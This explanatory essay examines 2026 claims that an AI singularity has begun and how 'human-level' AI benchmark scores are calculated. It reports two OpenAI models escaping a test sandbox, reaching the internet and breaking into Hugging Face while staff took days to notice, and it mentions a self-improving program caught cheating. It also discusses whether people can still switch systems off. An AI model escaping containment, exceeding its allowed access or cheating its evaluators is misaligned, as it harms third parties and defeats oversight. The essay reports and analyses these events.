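# Is generative AI approaching a technological singularity, and what does "human-level" performance measure?

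## What is a technological singularity, and who says one has begun?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to predict or control, usually because AI has started to improve AI. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for decades it interested mainly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. Business leaders took it up in 2026. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the payments company Stripe and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic each announced that a singularity had begun, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its foothills. A number of scientists replied that no singularity had begun. Much of the disagreement is about what the word means, because it covers several ideas and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

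Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or actions after training on large bodies of data. Most of those in the news are large language models, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Many now work as agents, meaning a program runs the model in a loop so it can carry out a long task step by step. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks covered in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions.

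Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Definitions differ over which people and which tasks. Gizmodo (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft first agreed to use profit instead, and would recognise AGI when a system could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Writers usually treat AGI as a milestone that might come before a singularity, so a person can believe that AGI already exists and still deny that a singularity has begun.

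### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a singularity in mathematics is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations that describe spacetime stop making sense. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word to human affairs. *Is This the Singularity?* quotes him as saying that the pace of technology gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people know it could not go on.

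The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965, in a paper called *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, reprints the central passage. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
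2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those better machines are ultraintelligent too, so they could design better ones still.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

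These steps produce a series of better and better machines, but they don't determine how fast the machines improve. Suppose that each machine is twice as capable as the last, that the first redesign takes a year, and that every later redesign takes half as long as the one before it. All the redesigns together then take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years, and capability goes to infinity at the two-year mark, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. If design problems instead get harder exactly as fast as the designers improve, every redesign takes a year, and capability doubles annually without ever reaching such a point. If the problems get harder faster than the designers improve, each redesign takes longer than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the five steps don't establish which of these cases holds. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and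 Peter Norvig have pointed out that improvement in a given technology tends to follow an S-curve, accelerating at first and then levelling off.

Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. Steps 3 and 4 depend only on the ability to design machines, so a system that surpassed every human engineer at AI research but was mediocre at everything else could still start the series. An intelligence explosion might therefore begin before anyone had built AGI.

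The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, says its defenders expect a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which humanity's fate depends largely on its dealings with artificial agents. He counts Russell and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom among those defenders. An observer would look for an AI system that designs a more capable successor while no person does the design work, a successor that does the same, and a shrinking interval between systems, which would take at least three systems in a row to see. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, notes that people can in principle check whether AI has reached the threshold of self-improvement without human direction.

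Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, gave the singularity its modern name and shifted the emphasis from the machines to their effect on people. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he used the term for the point at which people would have to discard their old models of the world because something more intelligent than them was shaping events. He thought Good's intelligence explosion was the likely cause. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought the triggering event would probably come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved".

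If Vinge's singularity had happened, informed people would find, repeatedly and across many fields, that their predictions for the coming year did no better than guesswork. A single astonishing result would not be enough evidence, since science has always produced some of those. Even a run of failed predictions would be hard to interpret while it was happening. In comments that The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reproduces, Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can return, without noticing any change. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it, so the sense of being at a critical moment is poor evidence that one is. He thinks people will be able to identify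 a singularity only in hindsight.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He forecasts that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. He calls this merger the Singularity. His method is to extend existing curves of technological progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2007 that this is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view, because extending the curves through 2045 means claiming to predict what happens past the point where Vinge said nobody could.

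Kurzweil's version is the easiest to test. His 2029 forecast requires a system that can do every task humans can, and his 2045 forecast requires people whose brains work together with machines on a vast scale. Even an impressive mathematical proof or hacking incident could not confirm this merger. Kurzweil still describes AI in terms of human growth, saying "That's a way of us expanding who we are" in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). In 2010, he put the accuracy of his own predictions at 86 percent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that some independent estimates were much lower.

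### The claims of 2026

According to Marcus, Musk was already talking about the singularity in January 2026. In February, Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, predicted that people would look back on the first quarter of the year as "the first quarter of the Singularity". Neither remark drew the attention that came later.

On 23 March Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he believed AGI had effectively arrived. AGI is different from a singularity, though news reports often list his remark among the declarations of one. The Week reported that Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". On 20 May Hassabis said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam places the remark after Google's annual developer conference, I/O, while Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*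 places it in the keynote. Shivam also reports that Hassabis called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal.

The July remarks followed a security incident. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, during an internal test of hacking skills, had escaped their sandbox (a sealed testing environment), reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Musk then replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post on X about recent AI advances that included the incident. Altman said in an interview on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", followed by "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes him as expecting the result to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

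Reports disagree about whether Musk or Altman spoke first. The Week put Musk's post a few weeks before Altman's interview, whereas Shivam wrote that Musk had endorsed Altman's framing. The post Shivam reproduces is dated 22 July. The interview came out on Saturday 25 July, which fits Al Jazeera's report and Quiroz-Gutierrez's statement on the Monday that it had appeared over the weekend. Musk therefore posted three days before the public could hear Altman, and he was replying to someone else. The longer gap in The Week may reflect one of Musk's earlier statements.

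Altman had made much the same claim thirteen months earlier, in a June 2025 essay called "The Gentle Singularity". The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon* quotes the essay, in which he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He was more careful in the essay than on the podcast. In a passage that Shivam quotes, he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", where recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, and he said that an AI rewriting its own code with no human help would be something different. He expected the transformation to be gradual, with each new ability soon seeming routine.

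Altman's podcast remark does not report a new threshold beyond the one in the essay. By his own account, that line had already been crossed by mid-2025, and Al Jazeera reports that he also said on the podcast that the world is entering the singularity gradually. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that, on Altman's view, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. This is a weakness in the claim, because it is hard to think of an observation, other than a long stall in progress, that would count against it. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2025) granted that Altman might be right about the event horizon but was more doubtful that the singularity would be gentle, having just described an experimental self-improving program whose developers caught it cheating.

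In a letter to investors on 19 August, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) obtained, Stripe wrote that 1 January 2026 had marked the "beginning of the singularity", by which it meant a major inflection in long-term trends. The figures Axios reported from the letter are commercial. Revenue in the first half of the year rose 41% on the year before, and 88% of the AI start-ups on a Forbes list of fifty were building on Stripe's platform. Stripe conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" (quoted in TechSpot, 2026).

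In a lecture to central bankers and finance officials on 17 October, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said of the singularity, "I believe that this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun", and then, "The singularity is here." Clark (2026) is slightly more cautious in *Import AI 477*, which puts the world "in the early stages of the singularity". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) summarises the mechanism he described, in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the improved infrastructure allows people to build more capable AI.

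More declarations of a singularity followed in late November, most of them prompted by an Anthropic mathematician's announcement on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The next day, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) led a *Fortune* package about a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. On 22 November, Musk replied to a post about the Riemann hypothesis by announcing that superintelligence had arrived, and added, "Welcome to the Singularity". He named no model and gave no evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has long been sceptical of language models, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

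Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote on the same Sunday that "Superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he was warning that future models could automate AI research and improve themselves, and that people could lose control of them.

Bauschard (2026) makes the fullest case that a singularity is under way in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, published on 28 November. He concedes that nobody had independently checked several of that month's results, but says his argument does not need all of them to hold. He argues that AI is producing new knowledge and that some of that knowledge goes into building better AI, and he writes that the word "singularity" was always about this loop. A mathematical proof by an AI supports only the first claim. Evidence for the second has to come from AI development itself. On that point, The Business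 Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year earlier.

### Which singularity each speaker means

The table pairs each claim with the idea it depends on. Where a speaker gave no definition, the pairing is based on the speaker's evidence or wording.

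| Speaker and date (2026) | Idea on which the claim depends | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, 23 March | AGI, with no singularity | Human-level performance over a stated range of tasks |
| Hassabis, 20 May | A singularity that is near but has not begun | Its later arrival |
| Musk, 22 July | None stated; the post he answered concerned AI advances and a hacking incident | Depends on the definition |
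| Altman, 25 July | Gradual change with early, partial self-improvement | Continued rapid progress |
| Stripe, 19 August | A break in economic trends | Growth figures that depart from the old trend and stay there |
| Clark, 17 October | A feedback loop through science and infrastructure, with people in it | Faster discovery across many sciences |
| Musk, 22 November | Superintelligence | Performance far above the best people in virtually every field |
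| Wang, 22 November | Good's explosion, as a forecast | AI systems that automate AI research |
| Bauschard, 28 November | Good's loop, without the condition that people have left it | AI-made discoveries that demonstrably improve AI |

Several of these claims could be true at once. Stripe's inflection could be real even if no machine ever designs its successor, and Huang can say that AGI exists and call the singularity made up without contradicting himself. None of the claims depends on Kurzweil's merger of people and machines. Musk and Wang come closest to a plain conflict, because on the same day one described superintelligence as having arrived and the other described it as still arriving.

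### The first replies

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, complained that none of the executives had defined the term, so he considered several definitions himself. He wrote that AI's growth is not beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off, and a person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He also wrote that Kurzweil's merger has plainly not happened, and that he does not think the future has become impossible to foresee. He called it "laughable" to suggest that AI has become Good's machine, which surpasses everyone at everything. To test that definition, he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and judged that AI could do no more than two of them.

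Some of Marcus's verdicts are more secure than others. His verdict on the merger is beyond dispute. The count of ten tasks is his own and predates the autumn's mathematical claims. It also tests Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, whereas the explosion needs only a machine that is better than people at designing AI. His verdict on the off switch is more open to challenge, because a switch helps only if people know they need to use it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told Al Jazeera that the attack on Hugging Face went on for several days before OpenAI's staff realised that the model had reached the internet. He nonetheless agreed with Marcus on the main question, saying that the singularity would most likely come through AI rapidly designing its own successors and that "We aren't there yet." Both men preferred Hassabis's term "foothills".

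Two other commentators largely agreed on what happened in the same incident but reached opposite conclusions because they applied different tests. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, sided with Altman because, in his view, AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group accepted that escaping the sandbox was part of what a singularity would involve. But he also required an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this "didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

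Citing Altman's statements as evidence, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said he did not believe the threshold had been met and that he thought Altman did not believe it either. Shivam reports that in June Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell's objection is strong if the threshold is Good's, since an explosion cannot be under way at a company whose chief executive expects people to do most of the research for nearly two more years. It has little force against the gentle version, because Altman had already disclaimed full self-improvement in his 2025 essay. Russell and Altman appear to agree about how much of the work AI does but disagree about whether to call this a singularity.

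Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, start from Vinge and look for two features, machines that improve themselves and machines that exceed human intelligence. On the first, they point out that a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are frozen by the time anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was the same afterwards as before. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but has a similar reservation, that using today's systems is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. But Good's argument requires only a machine that can design the next machine, and a frozen model could do that. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they add that AI's contributions to AI development, such as generating training data or writing code, are still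 part of a loop that people start. Clark would presumably agree, since people supervise the research in the loop he describes, but he and they disagree about whether a loop with people in it can count as self-improvement.

Their other objection concerns the word "surpass". They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether humans or language models are more intelligent, because human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, and a language model has neither a body nor needs. They say there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Good could answer that his definition doesn't require a single scale, because a machine that beat every person at every intellectual activity would have surpassed humanity however the scores were added up. That answer works for the machine he imagined. When a system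 is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, whether it has surpassed people depends on which tasks count and which people it is compared with. Huang's claim about AGI and Musk's about superintelligence both presuppose that someone has settled those two points.

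## Which people is an AI system compared with, and under what conditions?

A claim that an AI system performs at human level is incomplete without the reference group (average adults, paid crowd workers, professionals or the best in the world), the tasks, the conditions (time, tools, instructions and motivation), the number of attempts, and the cost. Researchers call the reference group's score on the same tasks a human baseline.

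The choice of comparison group alone can reverse a result. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared language models with people at deciding whether the word "they" was singular or plural. Crowd workers got about 69% right and local student annotators got 80.8%, so a model that scored 75% would be better than the first group and worse than the second. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English did no better than the others (68.5% against 69.0%), so calling participants "experts" means little unless someone has checked their expertise.

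### Two kinds of expert: MMLU and GPQA

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, scored 34.5%, where random guessing gives 25%. The researchers estimated the "expert" score of 89.8% without having a group of experts take the test. Many of the questions came from practice papers for real exams, so they used the 95th-percentile scores on those exams, such as around 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where no such score was available, they made what they called an educated guess.

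The 89.8% therefore describes a composite person who answers the medical questions like a top medical candidate and the legal questions like a top law candidate. Probably nobody could match it across all 57 subjects. It is less demanding in any single subject, because a licensing exam tests what people need to know to enter a profession.

GPT-3, the largest model the researchers tested in 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU, ahead of the crowd workers but less than halfway to the expert estimate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now exceed 90% and that 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in the answer key. Those errors could account for more than the margin by which a model at 91% beats the expert estimate, so MMLU can no longer show whether the best models are above expert level.

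GPQA, a set of 448 science questions, has a better baseline because people took the test. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Margondai and colleagues note that the specialists' score rises to 74% after discounting errors the specialists identified themselves. The human score therefore differs by at least 31 points depending on which of these two highly educated groups is used.

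Most current results are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and its selection rule affects the baseline. Its makers kept a question only if both specialists who checked it had answered correctly and most of the non-specialists had answered wrongly, so those specialists would score 100% on Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* nonetheless lists the 65% and 34% beside its Diamond results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives about 70% for specialists on Diamond.

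The choice of 65%, 70% or 74% as the human baseline used to matter, but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, now scores 96.3%. It would still be ahead if the baseline were wrong by ten or fifteen points. It has beaten PhD-level scientists at short questions in their own fields, and that result is well supported, but the comparison doesn't extend to the world's best scientists or to research.

### Counting attempts: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

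The ARC-AGI benchmarks come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. They consist of puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 members of the public in a conference room, paying them $115–150 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each correct task. Their results support four different human scores:

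| Way of counting | Human score |
|---|---|
| All attempts, including those on puzzles that the team later dropped | 62% |
| All attempts on the puzzles that survived selection | 66% |
| Success rate grouped by puzzle | 75% |
| Share of puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives a rounded figure of 60% for "typical humans off the street". A model that solved 70% of the puzzles would be above human level by the first two measures and below it by the others.

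The 100% is partly a product of the selection, since a puzzle could stay in the benchmark only if at least two people had made some progress on it in their first two tries. It also pools the results of a panel of up to ten people. If ten people each independently have a 62% chance of solving a puzzle, the probability that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.38¹⁰ − 10 × 0.62 × 0.38⁹, or about 99.9%. By the same rule, a model that solved each puzzle only 30% of the time would score 85% if it had ten tries. Pooling helps less in practice, because real puzzles vary in difficulty and failures cluster on the hard ones, but comparing a panel's score with a single system's is still misleading.

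*H-ARC* (2024) used a similar panel for the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. About ten people recruited online tried each task, with three attempts per person. For 98.8% of the tasks, at least one person found the solution. *H-ARC* takes this as evidence that human intelligence can in principle solve any ARC task. That is a reasonable conclusion about people as a group, but it doesn't show how well a typical person does.

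How models compared with people on ARC-AGI-1 also depended on cost. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first time a model had passed the nominal human baseline. The version of o3 OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. In July 2026, Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at negligible cost per task. On ARC-AGI-2, that is far above the average tester's score but below the panel's.

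### How human play enters the ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that testers had one attempt at each game and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they solved. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. ARC Prize discarded the sessions of people who had rushed through the games with little effort.

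An AI system's score is a comparison with these players, which ARC Prize calculates in four steps:

1. For each level, it ranks the people who completed the level by the number of actions they used, and takes the player in the middle. That player's count, *h*, is the human baseline.
2. If the AI completes the level in *a* actions, it earns (*h*/*a*)². Matching the baseline earns 100%, using twice as many actions earns 25%, and using five times as many earns 4%, at which point ARC Prize ends the run. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline.
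3. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that leaves levels unfinished can't make up the loss by playing the early ones quickly.
4. The final score is the average over all the games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move without losing marks, whereas the human testers had limited time.

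ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could then set an unfairly high standard, so the foundation switched to the median player and loosened the cap on each level. Together these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. Counting only people who completed the level matters more, because it excludes everyone who got stuck. In the game labelled bp35, only two of the 14 people who tried it finished, so those two set the baseline for its last level.

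The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, but a reader could easily take it for a typical person's score. In the foundation's own table for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with the whole game solved. Alberto wrote that people "reliably score >90%", without giving a source. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a lower figure, but it based the estimate on ARC Prize's gameplay logs.

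*momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, accused the foundation of manipulating the comparison: "They cook their metrics to guarantee high human scores". The complaint is right about the launch announcement, which compared two different measurements: the share of games that somebody could solve (100%) and the squared efficiency of a single AI system (below 1%). But if OpenAI's estimate is roughly correct, the average tester still led every model in March by nearly 50 points on the foundation's own formula, which is a large gap, though smaller than the announcement's gap of nearly 100.

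The choice of tasks also favours people. ARC Prize sent back any game that fewer than two testers could finish, so the benchmark excludes games that AI could win but people could not. Its private games are also harder than its public ones. Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses private games.

### Why GPT-6 Astra had two scores

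On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two results for it on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. They came from different harnesses. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and carries the model's moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down.
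- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grows too long it condenses the record, a step called compaction.

OpenAI had complained about the official set-up in July. It found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and that the harness deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

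Chollet accepted part of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings that every customer can use fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because they all play through the same interface. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the testers' conditions, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize would reply that a future AGI should be able to win even through the minimal interface. ARC Prize also tried a third set-up in which Astra could write and run its own software tools,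 but warned that this no longer matched the human tests, because the testers had no such tools.

Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing its reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase for two models released in the same summer.

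How Astra compares with people also depends on the reference group. Its score of 62.7% is below that of the median player who completed each level, but above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester. That estimate is for the public games, which are easier, so the average tester would probably have scored lower on the private ones. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also beat the median successful player, using fewer actions on 96% of levels.

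Astra also cost roughly ten times as much as people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The human testers cost about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, which would be about $35 for each game solved at the public games' success rate. ARC Prize also priced the electricity a human brain would use, at 0.067 cents a game, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the price of a model's output, which also covers chips, buildings and staff.

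### What a flawed baseline can show

Human baselines elsewhere are often weaker than ARC Prize's. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations. Romero and colleagues, one of whom is also named Kevin Wei, cite three problems from that review: samples are small or consist of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answer different sets of questions, and results are reported without an estimate of uncertainty.

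*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) gives examples from SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which models roughly matched human scores within about a year of its 2019 release. Some of the human scores were majority votes among several annotators. If five people each get 80% of the questions right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, so a model could beat each of the five and still score below the human baseline. Other baselines used only 100 questions, which leaves a margin of error of about six points either side of a score of 90%, so a two-point lead was too small to show that a model was better than people.

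Test conditions can distort a result even more than sampling does. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, the cases were extreme, and the researchers didn't let the doctors use a search engine or ask a colleague, which doctors can normally do. The study was a preprint, and its authors had ties to Microsoft, which built the system. It shows only that the system beat unaided generalists at diagnosing rare diseases.

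The time limit can also reverse a result. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. These scores are out of date because newer systems have replaced those agents, but sensitivity to the time limit remains a problem for any such comparison.

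Human baselines still have value despite these problems. Romero and colleagues say they don't object to using people as a reference, and argue that such comparisons are needed to judge when AI can automate people's work and what risks it poses. An imperfect baseline is informative when readers know who was tested and under what conditions, because they can then work out how far a fault might move the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why. By that standard, MMLU's 34.5% is usable as a figure for crowd workers, and its 89.8% is usable if it is labeled an estimate.

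Romero and colleagues propose replacing these separate groups with the whole world population. If a proportion *p* of all people could answer a question, they define its difficulty as −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where the base B sets how quickly the levels get harder. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. Scores on different tests would then share a scale. No test has sampled the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate from the people who took a test to everyone else, based on factors such as age, schooling and health. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of its subgroups and found low errors for the best version, but this check can't confirm the estimates for populations that nobody has tested.

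Even when the human baseline is sound, a program can match a human score without having the ability that the score is supposed to indicate. Dileep George, then at the AI company Vicarious, described an example in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (2017). A program had learned to play the Atari game Breakout at what its developers called human level, but George reported that even a change in screen brightness, which doesn't affect people, badly damaged its play. He called such uses of "human-level" meaningless and wanted to reserve the term for benchmarks that require learning from a few examples, coping with situations unlike those in training, and handling new tasks.

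ARC-AGI-3 comes close to meeting those conditions. Its players have one chance to learn an unfamiliar game, and ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. It had reason to do so, because Google's Gemini 3 had used ARC's colour code correctly in an earlier test without being told it, which suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. Astra's result is therefore much harder to dismiss than the Breakout program's. Even so, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) cautions that human-like efficiency does not show that a model and a person have learned the same thing. ARC Prize said Astra had surpassed human parity on its measure but declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks.

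## How is a percentile against human test-takers worked out?

Claims that an AI system performs at human level are often stated as a percentile, the share of a reference group that a given score beats. In the best-known example, OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Using the same score, a later study found that GPT-4's percentile could be anywhere from the 90th to the 45th, depending on the comparison group.

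### From a raw score to a rank

Getting from a set of answers to a percentile takes four steps:

1. Graders count the correct answers and add any points for essays, which gives a raw score.
2. A formula or conversion table turns the raw score into a scaled score, so that people who took easier and harder versions of the exam are comparable. For the multiple-choice parts of the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) multiplies the share of correct answers by 40 and adds 130. GPT-4's score of 163 on the quantitative part therefore corresponds to 82.5% correct.
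3. The researchers choose a reference group and obtain the distribution of its scaled scores.
4. The percentile rank is the percentage of that group with a lower score. GPT-4's 163 put it at about the 80th percentile of people who take the GRE.

The usual rule for ties is to count half of the people with the same score as having scored lower. If 12 people in a group of 20 scored lower and four scored the same, the rank is (12 + 2)/20, or the 70th percentile. The rule matters most on exams with few possible marks. Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, have only five. GPT-4 got the top mark in biology, but so did 15% of the students, so OpenAI reported a range from the 85th to the 100th percentile and used the lower end in its chart. Counting half the ties would have put GPT-4 at the 92.5th percentile.

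The reference group usually affects the percentile more than the rule for ties does. Suppose a weak group's scores follow a bell curve, and a model scores 1.28 standard deviations above the group's mean. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are.) About 90% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the model is at the 90th percentile. In a stronger group whose bell curve has the same spread but a mean 0.8 standard deviations higher, the same score is only 0.48 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 68th percentile.

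Percentiles also exaggerate differences in the middle of the distribution, where most people score. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) tested two OpenAI models on an exam for trainee plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 78%. Among 1,255 trainees, GPT-3.5 ranked at the 3rd percentile and GPT-4 at the 97th, because nearly all the trainees had scored between the two models. A further gain of 20 points could have raised GPT-4's rank by at most three percentiles.

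### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two longer writing tasks. The multiple-choice and written halves are each worth 200 points. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. The most common pass mark is 270.

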